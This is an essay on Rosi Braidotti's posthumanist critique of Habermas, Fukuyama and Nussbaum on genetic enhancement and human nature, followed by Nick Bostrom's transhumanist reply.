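# Rosi Braidotti's critique of Habermas, Fukuyama and Nussbaum on technology and human nature

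## What Habermas, Fukuyama and Nussbaum defend

Humanism is the view that human beings share a rational, self-governing nature, which gives them special worth and grounds values that hold for everyone. Around 2000, advances in genetics made an old question about that nature practical: would anything morally important change if parents could choose some of their children's genes? The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama both argued that a great deal would change. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum has written mostly about education and justice, and defends a universal account of what people need to live with dignity. They are discussed together here because the philosopher Rosi Braidotti rejects all three in *The Posthuman* (2013), on the ground that each responds to new technology and a globalised economy with an old picture of the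 human being.

In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) starts from 1973, when scientists first took apart and recombined elements of a genome, and 1978, when in vitro fertilisation began to make human embryos available in the laboratory. By 2001, clinics in some countries could use preimplantation genetic diagnosis to test an embryo at the eight-cell stage and decide from the result whether to implant it, but nobody could yet rewrite an embryo's genes to order. Germany banned the test, and its politicians were debating whether to lift the ban.

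Most of the philosophical quarrel concerned that further step, and in particular enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities beyond what health requires. Bioconservatives oppose enhancement on the ground that it damages human nature or dignity. On the other side, defenders of liberal eugenics wanted to leave genetic choices about children to parents and the market instead of the state. They thought this difference enough to separate them from the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted governments to breed better citizens. Transhumanism is a wider movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. In Macmillan's extract from *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama presents his opponents' case fairly. They argue that evolution made human beings what they are and is still changing them, that humans have no fixed characteristics beyond a general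 ability to choose what to be, and that an accidental set of emotions is a poor guide to what is right.

### Habermas on the designed child

Habermas's book surprised people who knew his work, because he had long held that philosophers in a society with many faiths and outlooks can work out which rules are just, meaning equally good for everyone, but have no authority to say which kind of life is good. He calls questions about just rules "moral" and questions about who we are and how we want to live "ethical", and the argument depends on keeping the two apart. *Habermas and the Question of Bioethics* reports that some of his students thought he had now departed from his own approach by taking a substantive position on ethical questions.

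Habermas rejects the usual argument against embryo research, that an embryo is a person with human rights. In his view, dignity in the strict sense exists between people who recognise one another as equals, and a child enters those relationships at birth. He thinks prepersonal life still deserves protection, but he worries mainly about a future young adult who learns that another person selected her traits.

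The first premise concerns what medicine may do. A doctor who repairs a gene for a terrible disease treats a patient who cannot consent, but the doctor can reasonably presume consent because the patient, once grown, would almost certainly have wanted to escape the disease. Habermas allows this presumption only for evils so extreme that everyone can be expected to reject them, so a couple who would like a musical child cannot rely on it. For him, therapy differs from enhancement in whether consent can be presumed, however deep the intervention goes, and he compares gene therapy for plainly medical ends to the fight against epidemics. He admits that the line is hard to find in practice, since a stronger immune system is an improvement that also suits the aims of medicine. He thinks legislators will have to keep redrawing the line, with presumed consent as their guide.

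Habermas also distinguishes the "grown" from the "made". An engineer imposes a design on passive material, while a farmer, doctor or traditional breeder has to work with an organism that regulates itself. Habermas sees a kind of respect in this adjustment, which grows stronger the closer the creature is to us. The genetic designer takes the engineer's attitude toward the beginnings of a person. Habermas explains the effect on that person with the philosopher Helmuth Plessner's distinction between *being* a body and *having* one. People first live as bodies, and only later learn to see their own as an object. Someone who discovers that her parents specified part of her make-up would have to regard that part as a product, though she had taken it to be simply herself.

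Liberal eugenicists compare choosing a child's genes to ordinary parental pressure, since parents already hire tutors, send children to training camps and even give them growth hormone. Habermas's reply, which is central to the book, is that parents bring up a child by speaking to it and have reasons for their demands, even if the child is still too young to weigh them. Years later the child can dispute those reasons and break away. Habermas thinks that even a neurosis can be resolved by looking back in this way. A genetic program, by contrast, is "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". A daughter who wanted to play the violin and learns that her parents chose her genes for mathematical talent can resent the decision, but she cannot undo it by arguing with them. Her parents have become co-authors of her life, and Habermas holds that a person must be able to see herself as the sole author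 of her life to take full responsibility for it. He draws on Hannah Arendt, who tied the human power to begin something new to the fact of birth, a beginning that no other person controls.

Habermas's argument does not assume that genes fix character. He would object even if the parents' program did very little, because the damage comes from the child's knowing about it: "The change would take place in the mind." He grants that a child may happily adopt her parents' wish as her own and suffer no alienation, but the parents cannot know this beforehand. Nor does he think they can avoid the risk by choosing something useful in any life, such as a good memory or high intelligence. Not being able to forget can be a curse, and a very clever child may have to live with envy or ceaseless ambition. These are conjectures about the psychology of people who did not exist in 2001, and he words them as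 such. At one point he asks why people should not get used to genetic programming and say "so what?"

The fourth premise depends less on what the child feels. Habermas argues that egalitarian morality assumes that no person's dependence on another is irreversible in principle. Children outgrow their dependence on their parents. They will always owe their parents their existence, but this does not determine what sort of people they become. A designed person's relation to her designer is new because the two can never change places. Habermas thinks a democracy could not repair this by passing a law on which traits parents may choose. A law that bound parents to collective goals would violate their private autonomy, and one that merely gave permission would still leave each couple solely responsible for a one-sided decision about somebody else.

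Even so, he does not claim to have proved that enhancement violates anyone's rights, because no person yet exists to be wronged at the moment of intervention. The designer puts at risk the later person's ability to see herself as a full member of the moral community, and Habermas thinks the ordinary rules of morality cannot be used to condemn a practice that changes who is able to take part in morality at all. He therefore appeals to a *species ethic*, the shared self-understanding of human beings as free and equal members of one species. As the philosopher Mary Varney Rorty summarizes it, we are individual authors of our own lives, we meet others as persons of equal birth who are authors of theirs, and we want to be moral. Habermas argues that we should keep this self-understanding because a life without moral respect, guilt or forgiveness would be unbearable. He concedes that this argument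 lacks the compelling force of a strict moral reason. On the strength of it he urges caution, and he thinks a legal right to a genetic inheritance free from artificial interference can be defended, with room for medical exceptions.

In a postscript of January 2002, Habermas denies that he is defending a natural or holy order that technology must not violate, although the book's title may suggest that he is. Unaltered genes matter to him because no other person chose them. He would drop his objection if the child could painlessly reverse the genetic change, or if an adult chose it for herself.

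Habermas wrote only one book on the subject, which *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* calls his only work on bioethics. After gene-edited children were born in China in 2018, the matter was no longer science fiction, but he did not revise his argument. In an interview with Steinmetz-Jenkins (2025), *Jürgen Habermas Still Believes in Modernity*, he named genetic discoveries in reproductive medicine, artificial intelligence at work and the decline of American power as developments whose meaning "for us as human beings" philosophers should help to explain, but he did not reopen the argument. His last public essay, which Pensky (2026) dates to November 2025 in *Jürgen Habermas*, was about European unity. He died on 14 March 2026, as Verovšek (2026) records in *Habermas's Gaza Misjudgment Does Not Doom His Legacy*.

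### Fukuyama on human nature and equal rights

In the same interview, Habermas rejected the belief, popular in the 1990s, that history had ended, saying he "never believed in that naïve idea". The idea came from Fukuyama, who argued in 1989 that liberal democracy and the market economy no longer had a serious rival. According to *Natural Right and Biotechnology* in the Claremont Review of Books, he admitted ten years later that he could not refute one objection, that history cannot be over while science continues. He responded to this objection in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002).

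Fukuyama (2002), presenting *Our Posthuman Future* at the Carnegie Council, explained why biology worried him more than other sciences. He argued that revolutionaries from France to Cambodia had tried to remake society and failed, causing horrendous harm, because they misunderstood human nature. People care first for their kin and friends, and only weakly for humanity at large, so a state that abolishes private property and subordinates the family meets resistance it cannot overcome. But someone who understood the brain would have much better tools than the revolutionaries, who relied on crude ones such as the labour camp. *Toward a More Communitarian Future?* summarises the conclusion that biotechnology alone could remake the human nature that liberal democracy was designed to serve.

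Fukuyama describes four ways this might happen, and only the last involves engineering genes. First, scientists may find genetic causes of behaviour that people would prefer not to hear about. Second, doctors already prescribe drugs that alter temperament. His example is Ritalin, which gives restless schoolboys a medical shortcut to self-control, once seen as a matter of character. He calls it close to an agent of social control, though well-meaning parents and teachers administer it. Third, longer lives would be good for each person but, he thinks, bad for society, since institutions and opinions change largely because one generation replaces another. The fourth, genetic engineering, is the most powerful because the change passes to all descendants.

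Fukuyama defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that come from genes rather than the environment. "Typical" is a statistical term that describes where most people fall in a distribution, so exceptions do not refute it. He also posits an essential human quality, which he calls Factor X, that commands respect and lies beneath accidental traits such as class, skin colour or talent. The Christian Century lists its contents as reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. The study guide SuperSummary adds sociability, sentience and consciousness, and stresses that Factor X is the totality of these features. An engineer who improved one of them, or removed an awkward emotion, might therefore disturb the whole without meaning to.

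Fukuyama's step from nature to rights relies on the view that human beings have a nature which sets ends for them, which the philosopher Levy calls broadly Aristotelian in a review of *Our Posthuman Future*. In the Carnegie talk, Fukuyama argues from history. When Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, black Americans and women had no political rights, because the men who held power believed that both groups lacked the necessary intelligence or character. Fukuyama says that rights were extended as it became plain that this was false. Near the end of his life, Jefferson wrote that nature had not made some people with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them. Fukuyama takes this as an empirical claim that has been true of the species so far, but that might become untrue if parents could buy genetic improvements for their children. The rich would get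 them first and fix their social advantages in their children's bodies, and after some generations the principle of equality would lose its factual basis.

Fukuyama's fear differs from Habermas's. If every child received the same enhancement for free, Fukuyama would worry much less about inequality, although he would still fear for Factor X. Habermas would object just as strongly, because someone else would still have designed each child.

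Fukuyama recommends regulating biotechnology, although he thought the deregulation of the Reagan and Thatcher years was mostly right. He would steer biotechnology toward therapy and away from redesigning human beings. He thinks this is possible because governments already slow medical research with rules on experiments with human subjects. As CBHD's *A Review of the Book Our Posthuman Future* notes, he wants government institutions to evaluate and regulate new techniques. In *Beyond Bioethics* (2006), he and Franco Furger drew up a detailed proposal for the United States.

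Fukuyama's opposition to enhancement hardened, if anything, and in 2004 he nominated transhumanism in *Foreign Policy* as one of the world's most dangerous ideas. But he has changed his mind about information technology, which he used to contrast with biotechnology. In the 2002 preface to *Our Posthuman Future*, quoted in Cromartie (2002), he described the information revolution as "quite conducive to the spread of liberal democracy". By 2021, writing with two colleagues in *Foreign Affairs*, he was treating the large internet platforms as a threat to democracy. This change doesn't undermine the case against genetic redesign, but biotechnology no longer looks like the exception among new technologies that he had taken it to be.

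### Nussbaum's universalism

Nussbaum's humanism began as an argument about universities. In *Cultivating Humanity* (1997) she defends courses on non-Western cultures, women and race, drawing on the Stoic idea that each of us belongs both to the community we are born into and to humankind as a whole. An education for world citizens should teach people to examine their own traditions, recognise ties to human beings far away, and imagine the lives of people very different from themselves. *Not for Profit* (2010) criticises governments that cut the humanities in favour of technical skills with a quick economic return. She argues that a country can grow richer this way and still end up with citizens who cannot criticise authority or sympathise with a stranger. She objects to treating growth as the only measure of success, but not to science itself.

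RealClearReligion's *Martha Nussbaum's Flawed Humanism* (2020) reviews her later book *The Cosmopolitan Tradition*, on Cicero, Marcus Aurelius, Hugo Grotius and Adam Smith, and finds in all four an attachment to a universal natural standard that applies within and between nations. Nussbaum keeps the universality but corrects the tradition on material need. The Stoics believed that poverty cannot harm a person's dignity, so they called for respect but said much less about food. Nussbaum replies that hunger and lack of schooling damage the powers that deserve respect.

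Nussbaum uses the capabilities approach to define what dignity requires. She judges a society by what each person is actually able to do and be, and considers it unjust if anyone falls below a minimum level in any of ten areas. The online journal Public Discourse lists these as life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; the emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; concern for other species; play; and control over one's environment. In her view, a surplus in one area does not make up for a deficit in another, and a high national average does not make up for one person's deficit. Governments owe people these capabilities, but people may choose not to use them, as when someone with enough to eat decides to fast. LSE Review of Books' *Martha Nussbaum: The public philosopher as practitioner* (2012) accurately describes her as committed to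 Aristotle's ethics but, as a liberal, suspicious of his demand that society organise itself around one common idea of the good.

*Frontiers of Justice* (2006) applies the capabilities approach to cases where Nussbaum thinks social contract theory fails. Philosophers in the social contract tradition imagine rough equals who agree on rules for their mutual advantage. A person with a severe mental disability may offer the others no advantage, and poor foreigners and animals have no part in the agreement. The New York Review of Books describes the book as a treatise on justice for disabled people, foreigners and animals. Nussbaum starts from what a being needs to flourish, so she does not have to ask what it can offer in return.

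Nussbaum takes up genetics in her work on disability. In December 2000 she reviewed *From Chance to Choice* for *The New Republic*. The book, by Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler, argues that justice may sometimes require genetic intervention, above all to prevent serious disease. Five weeks later she published an essay in *The New York Review of Books* on three books about care and disability, one of them by the philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha lives with very severe impairments. In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum insists that Sesha is fully an equal citizen, to whom society owes expensive and attentive care. She also writes that if doctors could have prevented such severe impairments by genetic engineering in the womb, a decent society would have done it.

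Habermas could agree, since this is therapy with presumed consent, but Nussbaum reaches the same conclusion without his premises. Her argument does not depend on whether the daughter would have a designer or whether a genome has a natural origin. She also does not derive human nature from the typical genetic endowment, as Fukuyama does. Her list is openly a judgement about which human abilities are worth protecting, and it leaves out many typical ones, such as cruelty. Her theory gives a strong reason to raise people to a minimum by any safe means. It does not directly settle whether parents may raise a child far above that minimum, unless doing so pushes others below it. She is not a bioconservative, and her case for universal values does not depend on Habermas or Fukuyama being right about enhancement.

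In her later book *Justice for Animals* (2023), Nussbaum extends the capabilities approach to all sentient animals, each with its own form of life, and rejects the traditional hierarchy of nature that places humans at the top. She still holds that some values are universal, but they now depend much less on the special worth of the human species, an idea that belongs to humanism in its usual sense.

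## Braidotti's alternative, and why she also rejects enhancement

Braidotti gives up far more of humanism than Nussbaum does. She is professor emerita at Utrecht University (Rosi Braidotti's website, 2026) and studied in Paris in the 1980s with Michel Foucault, Luce Irigaray and Gilles Deleuze, as she recalls in *Posthuman, All Too Human*, her Tanner Lectures at Yale (Braidotti, 2017). She took her anti-humanism from them. Anti-humanism is the criticism, mainly French and dating from the 1960s, that the "universal" human being is a historical norm that excludes many people. She calls her own position critical posthumanism. It replaces the autonomous individual with a subject formed through its relations to other people, animals, the earth and machines.

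### "Man" as a standard

Braidotti (2013), in *The Posthuman*, begins with Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man, the drawing of a naked man whose outstretched limbs touch a circle and a square. Humanists saw him as perfectly proportioned, rational and able to improve himself almost without limit, and took him as a model for everyone. Irigaray and other feminists pointed out that he is also male, white, European and able-bodied. Braidotti objects that people have used him as the measure of humanity, so that being "different from" him comes to mean being "less than" him, and women, colonised peoples and animals all rank below him.

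Braidotti argues that humanism's idea of the human was never a statistical average of the kind Fukuyama relies on, since most people look nothing like Leonardo's Vitruvian Man. She is also less convinced than he is that rights spread through the correction of false beliefs. In her Yale lectures, she recalls Olympe de Gouges, who wrote a declaration of the rights of women in 1791 and died on the guillotine, and Toussaint Louverture, who tried to apply the French principle of equality to the slaves of Haiti until the French crushed his government. For her, such cases show that "human" has been a title that carries privileges, and that those who held it could refuse it to others.

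Braidotti still shares some ideals with humanists, and names freedom as her favourite. But she rejects the self-governing individual. She thinks that individualism is a product of European history that liberals mistake for human nature, and that it encourages selfishness as well as responsibility.

### Dolly the sheep and self-organising matter

Many of Braidotti's allies on the left criticised "human nature" by distinguishing what is natural from what society makes. Simone de Beauvoir's remark that one is not born but becomes a woman is the famous example. The distinction is politically useful because people can change what people have made. Braidotti admires this work but thinks science has made it outdated. She proposes a *nature–culture continuum*, the thesis that no sharp line separates what is natural from what is made.

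The thesis is based on the philosophy of Baruch Spinoza, who rejected Descartes's division of the world into mind and body and held that everything belongs to a single substance. Deleuze and other French philosophers revived Spinoza from the late 1960s. Braidotti combines their reading of him with the biological idea that living things organise themselves. A cell, for example, keeps rebuilding its own parts without outside direction. If this is true of bacteria as well as humans, she argues, intelligence and vitality can't belong only to human minds.

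The biology supports only part of this. The biologist Francisco Varela, on whom Braidotti draws, reserved self-organisation in this sense for organisms. She follows Deleuze's co-author Félix Guattari in extending it to machines, which is a philosophical decision, not a biological finding.

Braidotti's best illustration is Dolly, the sheep that scientists in Scotland cloned in 1996 from an udder cell of an adult ewe. She calls Dolly "no longer an animal but not yet fully a machine". Dolly had no father and owed her existence to a research programme with investors behind it, yet she lived and aged as sheep do. Braidotti adds, with some indignation, that Dolly died of rheumatism and was stuffed and put in a museum. (Dolly did have arthritis, but vets put her down because of a lung disease.) Dolly does not fit Habermas's distinction between the grown and the made, because she was both. Braidotti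 thinks more and more living things are both, including people whose bodies depend on technology.

Braidotti writes in her introduction that people may respond to the nature-culture continuum with playful experiments on the body, moral panic or attempts to profit from genetics. The continuum alone doesn't justify every response, so she needs a further argument to choose between them.

### Zoe and the relational subject

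Braidotti starts from two Greek words for life. She uses *bios* for the life that philosophers have traditionally reserved for human beings, and *zoe* for the self-organising life that runs through all species. Her ethical proposal, "zoe-centred egalitarianism", is to value *zoe* for itself and to stop ranking species with humans at the top.

Braidotti observes that companies already ignore the boundary between species, since a firm can profit from the genes of a seed, a mouse or a person. She cites newspaper figures from 2003 that put the farm subsidy for each cow at $803 in the European Union and $2,555 in Japan, when income per head in Ethiopia was $120. Animals gain little from this kind of equality, which makes all of them, and many people, equally disposable. She intends zoe-centred equality as the opposite, a bond between living things that does not depend on money.

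Braidotti also doesn't want simply to give animals human rights. She thinks the gesture is noble but flawed, because it again treats the human as the model and overlooks what is particular to each animal. Her own example, OncoMouse, shows how hard it is to find an alternative. OncoMouse was the first patented animal, a mouse that scientists engineered to develop cancer so that they could study the disease. Braidotti follows the biologist and feminist theorist Donna Haraway in treating the mouse as kin, a mammal that suffers so that other mammals may live. She insists that people are accountable for the welfare of such creatures. But she also says that the ground between human and animal must stay "normatively neutral" so that new ways of relating can emerge, which gives cancer researchers no guidance on whether to breed more of these mice.

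On this view, the person becomes a relational subject. One of Braidotti's examples is the American drone that helped to bomb Muammar Gaddafi's convoy in Libya in 2011. It took off from Sicily, and its operator steered it by satellite from near Las Vegas. She asks whether the operator still counts as a pilot. The operator could not have acted without the machine, the satellite and the military organisation around them, so the action is poorly described as one mind deciding and one body carrying out the decision. Braidotti thinks all human action is like this to some degree, so on her view nobody has ever been the sole author of their own life, which is the status Habermas wanted to protect.

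Braidotti's subject remains responsible despite all these connections, and it answers for itself from a particular place. She relies here on the *politics of location*, the feminist practice of stating the social and historical position from which one makes a claim. She also welcomes a 2012 article in *The Economist* on autonomous robots, which called for laws to settle whether the designer, the programmer, the manufacturer or the operator is at fault when a machine goes wrong. This is a fairly traditional way to assign blame, and it suggests that, at least in legal matters, her relational subject adds to the responsible individual more than it replaces that individual.

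### Reactive, analytic and critical posthumanism

Braidotti divides posthuman thought into three strands by how each treats the human subject. One strand, which she calls *reactive posthumanism*, responds to the posthuman condition by reasserting humanist ideals, and Nussbaum is her example.

The analytic strand comes from scholars who study science and technology. Sarah Franklin, Celia Lury and Jackie Stacey describe a "panhumanity" of people bound together by global connections and shared dangers. Nikolas Rose writes about new forms of citizenship based on biology, and Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies take an active part in people's moral decisions. Braidotti learns from all of them but finds them politically tame. She says they explain in detail how people live with new technologies but neglect what kind of subject this life produces. She also thinks Verbeek is wrong to credit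 artefacts with moral intentions, because in her view technology is normatively neutral.

Braidotti's own strand is the critical one. It draws on anti-colonial writers such as Frantz Fanon, and she includes several thinkers who never gave up on humanism. Edward Said wanted to criticise humanism in the name of humanism. Paul Gilroy holds Europeans to the Enlightenment ideals they betrayed in their colonies, and the ecofeminists Maria Mies and Vandana Shiva call for new universal values that begin with needs such as food and shelter. Braidotti is kinder to this neo-humanism, or present-day renewal of humanist values, than to Nussbaum's. She seems to favour thinkers who start from the experience of people whom the old humanist standard ranked low.

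In her Yale lectures, Braidotti places transhumanism on the humanist side, as a return to universalism "coupled with forms of enhancement". It is not one of the three strands, though transhumanists talk about the posthuman more than anyone.

### Why her liking for technology does not make her a transhumanist

Braidotti rejects enhancement even though she calls herself "rather technophilic". At Yale she spoke about the artificial meat that researchers at Maastricht University first grew from stem cells in 2013. The first burger cost $325,000, and by her account the price had since fallen to just over $11. She thought that environmentalists and vegetarians should be delighted, and was surprised by the slight disgust she encountered in public debates. Given her enthusiasm for artificial meat, she is unlikely to object to a technique because it is unnatural.

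Braidotti's first objection is to the economy in which people would enhance themselves. She borrows "possessive individualism" from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who used it for the belief that each person owns their body and talents and owes society nothing for them. She argues that advanced capitalism ties experiments with the self to this belief and to profit. It offers people an enormous range of ways to alter themselves, but they end up more alike because they all remain consumers. She would prefer non-profit experiments in what bodies can do, carried out collectively, that might change what people want.

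Braidotti applies the word "cyborg" to the underpaid workers who keep the digital economy going and hardly benefit from it, as much as to the fighter pilots and athletes it usually brings to mind. Her lectures include a photograph of greenhouses at El Ejido in Spain. She says they look like stations on the moon, but the workers who pick the produce are mostly unregistered migrants.

Braidotti also accuses transhumanists of contempt for the flesh and of fantasizing about escaping the body's finite matter. For a follower of Spinoza, this fantasy misunderstands what a person is, because the mind cannot be separated from the body and moved elsewhere. It also repeats the old philosophical habit of placing reason above the body. Philosophers who did this tended to rank the people they associated with the body, above all women, below those they associated with reason.

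The deepest objection comes from the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, whom Braidotti quotes at length. Hayles wrote in 1999 that the danger lies in grafting the posthuman onto the liberal idea of the self as an autonomous will destined to control nature, not in the posthuman itself. If such a self gets a longer life and a faster mind, it will control more. Braidotti calls this a change of quantity without a change of quality.

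This is why Braidotti rejects both "conservative nostalgia" and "neo-liberal euphoria". Habermas and Fukuyama, whom she accuses of something close to panic, want to protect the autonomous individual from technology, while transhumanists want to use technology to strengthen that individual. She thinks both sides are wrong to defend the autonomous individual.

Her tone toward transhumanism has since hardened. *Posthuman Feminism* (2022) has a section called "The Transhumanist Delusion", in a chapter that also covers neoliberal feminism and the mutations of capitalism. She also observes there that the Covid-19 pandemic led people to put their hopes in vaccines while growing more dependent on the high-tech economy that, in her view, had caused the problem. The Auerbach Institute in Cologne summarises her research as describing a time when transhumanism "becomes the official ethos of capitalism".

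The Berggruen Institute's *Rosi Braidotti* lists her as a 2025 fellow on a project about future humans. In her essay for the institute's *cosmic bells*, she discusses the charge that the transhumanist project of the "tech-billionaires" threatens democracy. The podcast Extrapolate with Rob Hof advertises an interview with her on the same theme. In the essay, she also accuses transhumanists of contradicting themselves by arguing that computational systems have advantages over the human brain, which takes away humans' special status, while claiming to be completing the rationalist project of the Enlightenment. This looks more like a tension than a contradiction, since someone can believe that a computer reasons better than any human and still care about reason and rights.

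In February 2026 she talked about technology and climate change on Australian radio. The notice on her website, *Can ‘planetary civics’ save us from techno-catastrophe?* (2026), presents her outlook as hopeful without blind optimism and critical without despair. She rejected much the same two extremes in 2013, but her emphasis is now on the political power of the people who own the technology.

### The transhumanist reply

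The transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gives a serious answer to much of this in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), although he was replying to Fukuyama, Habermas and the American bioethicist Leon Kass, not to Braidotti. He argues that adults should be free to alter their own bodies and that parents should normally be free to choose enhancements for their children. In his view, nature is a poor guide to what is good, because cancer, dementia and the capacity for cruelty are also natural.

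Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, every person's right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, which people have to very different degrees. He argues that a posthuman being could have both without anyone else losing their moral status. Nobody lost full moral status when Western societies extended it to men without property, women and non-white people. Bostrom says Habermas's designed child would have as much choice in life as a child whose genes were left to chance, and perhaps more if the changes widened her abilities. He recalls that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer severe psychological damage.

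Bostrom is closer to Braidotti than either side tends to admit. He calls human nature "dynamic, partially human-made, and improvable", and she could accept the first two adjectives as roughly describing the nature–culture continuum. He also describes transhumanism as an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment, so she is right about its origins. Yet the bibliography of *The Posthuman* lists only his history of the movement, not this paper. Transhumanists neglected her tradition too. In *On the Importance of Being a Cyborg Feminist*, Munkittrick (2009) recommends Bostrom's work to fellow transhumanists but complains that their intellectuals dismiss Foucault, Judith Butler and Haraway, who are among Braidotti's main sources.

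Braidotti's charge about the body does not apply to this version of transhumanism. Bostrom mentions immersive virtual reality and artificial intelligence as coming technologies, but the improvements he defends are mostly longer health, better minds and more control over moods, and a person can want all of these without wanting to leave the body. Her charge about money is stronger, since he says little about who would own the technology. Still, he wants enhancements to be widely available, and he thinks social problems such as inequality need social remedies. A liberal could agree with everything Braidotti says about patents and profit and still conclude that a public health service should provide enhancement free of charge.

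Much in *The Posthuman* suggests that she would then drop most of her objection. She includes "enhanced peoples" among the groups excluded by the old standard of Man. In her conclusion she celebrates the South African runner Oscar Pistorius, who competed at the 2012 Olympics on carbon-fibre legs, as "the first enhanced human" to do so. He is an awkward example, because artificial legs replace a capacity that most people have, and people long disputed whether his blades gave him more than that. But Braidotti shows no sign of objecting to his competing, and she writes that such extensions and enhancements of the body "are here to stay". Besides, if technology is normatively neutral, as she told Verbeek, the technique itself can't be at fault.

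Even if a free public clinic offered enhancement, Braidotti would still object to the ideal behind it. When Bostrom lists the gains from enhancement, he assumes a scale on which more intelligence and self-control are better, and Braidotti's history of "Man" describes how people ranked near the bottom of such scales have been treated. Bostrom can reply that he distinguishes two senses of dignity, so a person may rank low in excellence and keep full moral status. He is right in principle, but Braidotti worries that societies have rarely kept the two apart. The long exclusion of women and colonised peoples supports her, though the eventual widening of rights supports him. She also relies on a scale of her own, which weakens her case. She wants people to gain in freedom, understanding and the power to form relationships, so she would find it hard to refuse a drug that reliably produced these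 gains.

Bostrom and Braidotti disagree most plainly about who should decide on enhancement. Bostrom leaves the choice to individuals and parents, and cites the state eugenics of the last century as a warning against any other arrangement. Braidotti writes that the limits of posthuman bodies "must become the object of collective discussions and decisions" throughout politics and civil society. She means something broader and more democratic than a eugenics board, but she doesn't explain what should happen when a woman wants to do something with her own body that conflicts with the collective decision.

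## Whether human nature sets a limit to biotechnology

Fukuyama thinks human nature rules out some of the things people might do with their bodies, which would make it easier to decide collectively what to allow. Habermas relies on a similar idea, his species ethic. Braidotti disagrees with both, though she says very little about their arguments.

### The "panic" passage

Braidotti's main comment is a single paragraph in the second chapter of *The Posthuman*. She groups Habermas and Fukuyama with the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk and with Giovanna Borradori, who interviewed Habermas and Jacques Derrida about terrorism after 11 September 2001. She says that all four are deeply concerned about the status of the human, seem struck by "moral and cognitive panic", and blame advanced technology. She shares their concern but, with her "distinct anti-humanist feelings", is less inclined to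 panic about moving the human from the centre and can see advantages in it. She doesn't set out what any of the four argued before turning to how companies profit from life.

Her other references to Habermas's book are even briefer. In the introduction she cites it as an example of anxiety about the posthuman. In *Affirmation versus Vulnerability* she mentions it in parentheses after the words "classical Kantians". In her German essay *Jenseits des Menschen*, she writes that the posthuman arouses enthusiasm and fear, and lists the book in a footnote to that sentence, alongside Fukuyama and Sloterdijk.

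Braidotti is less fair to Fukuyama. In *Transformations*, a chapter from her book *Transpositions*, Braidotti (2006) cites *Our Posthuman Future* for the "conservative's favourite fantasy" of an immutable human nature that capitalism serves best. In *A Critical Cartography of Feminist Post-postmodernism*, she cites the same book for the belief that market economies are inevitable. Both descriptions fit his 1989 essay on the end of history much better. Fukuyama wrote *Our Posthuman Future* because he feared that human nature could change, and in it he asks governments to restrain a market.

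Braidotti's list also oddly groups Habermas with Sloterdijk, whose ideas Habermas counted among the dangers. Habermas opposed Sloterdijk's 1999 lecture *Rules for the Human Zoo*, which discussed the breeding of human beings. *Rules for the Human Zoo* (2012), a blog post with the same title, connects that quarrel with the arguments in Habermas's *The Future of Human Nature*. In the book, Habermas mocks a "handful of freaked-out intellectuals" who read the tea leaves of "a naturalistic version of posthumanism", and self-styled Nietzscheans who dream of a battle between large-scale and small-scale breeders of men, an idea taken from Sloterdijk's lecture.

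Habermas's mockery does not really apply to Braidotti. He was attacking writers who dismissed equality as an illusion, whereas she wants to extend equality beyond the human species. He also wrote twelve years before *The Posthuman* appeared. Neither he nor Fukuyama seems to have answered her.

The word "panic" has some basis in Habermas's vocabulary. He writes of vertigo, and of revulsion at organisms that combine the genes of different species. He says that people react to research on embryos with "disgust at something obscene rather than moral indignation proper". Braidotti, who regards a cancer-prone laboratory mouse as kin, has almost the opposite reaction. But Habermas does not offer disgust as an argument. He describes his essay as an attempt to clarify "a rather mixed-up set of intuitions", and he even considers the attitude that Braidotti recommends. He asks why, after Copernicus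 moved the earth from the centre of the universe and Darwin moved human beings from the centre of nature, we should not accept this third displacement "with more composure". He suggests an answer in a speech printed in the same volume. New theories changed what people believed about their place in the world, but did not essentially change the everyday framework in which they hold one another responsible. He fears that genetic design could change that framework.

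### The grown and the made

Braidotti never turns her theory into an argument against Habermas, so the objections that follow are inferences from it. The most obvious is that if nature and culture form a continuum, he seems to lose the distinction he relies on between what has grown and what someone has made. Fenton argues directly in *Liberal Eugenics & Human Nature* that Habermas assumes a clear line between the natural and the manufactured, which medicine no longer allows anyone to take for granted. The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* adds that each person's genome records a long series of evolutionary accidents, so it is hard to see why it should have any special authority.

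Habermas could reply that he agrees the line between the grown and the made is disappearing, and that this is his complaint. He also recognizes that designing a child differs from building a bridge. He quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who pointed out that an organism is itself active, so the biotechnologist adds a new factor to a system that goes on working by itself. On this account, a designed child would be partly grown, much as Dolly the sheep was.

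Habermas's argument depends on the attitude of the person who intervenes, not on what kind of being an embryo is. A doctor treats the embryo as a person who will one day be able to say yes or no to the treatment, while a designer treats it as material for the designer's own purposes. Someone who has given up every boundary between nature and technology can still tell these attitudes apart. Habermas's worry about consent therefore still applies if one accepts the nature–culture continuum, as one would expect, since he denies in the postscript that he was defending a natural order.

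Habermas is more vulnerable when he says that a person can feel at one with her body only if she experiences it as natural, and that she needs a beginning outside anyone's control to see herself as the origin of her actions. If Braidotti is right that bodies and technology have long been mixed, many people already manage without such a beginning, or with one that was far from free of human control. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher made a similar point to Habermas, citing test-tube babies who had grown up and whom everyone treated as equals. Habermas replied that he was worried about how designed people would see themselves, not about how others would treat them. He has no evidence for this worry, and he admits that Arendt's idea of birth does not prove that a designed person would lose the sense of being herself.

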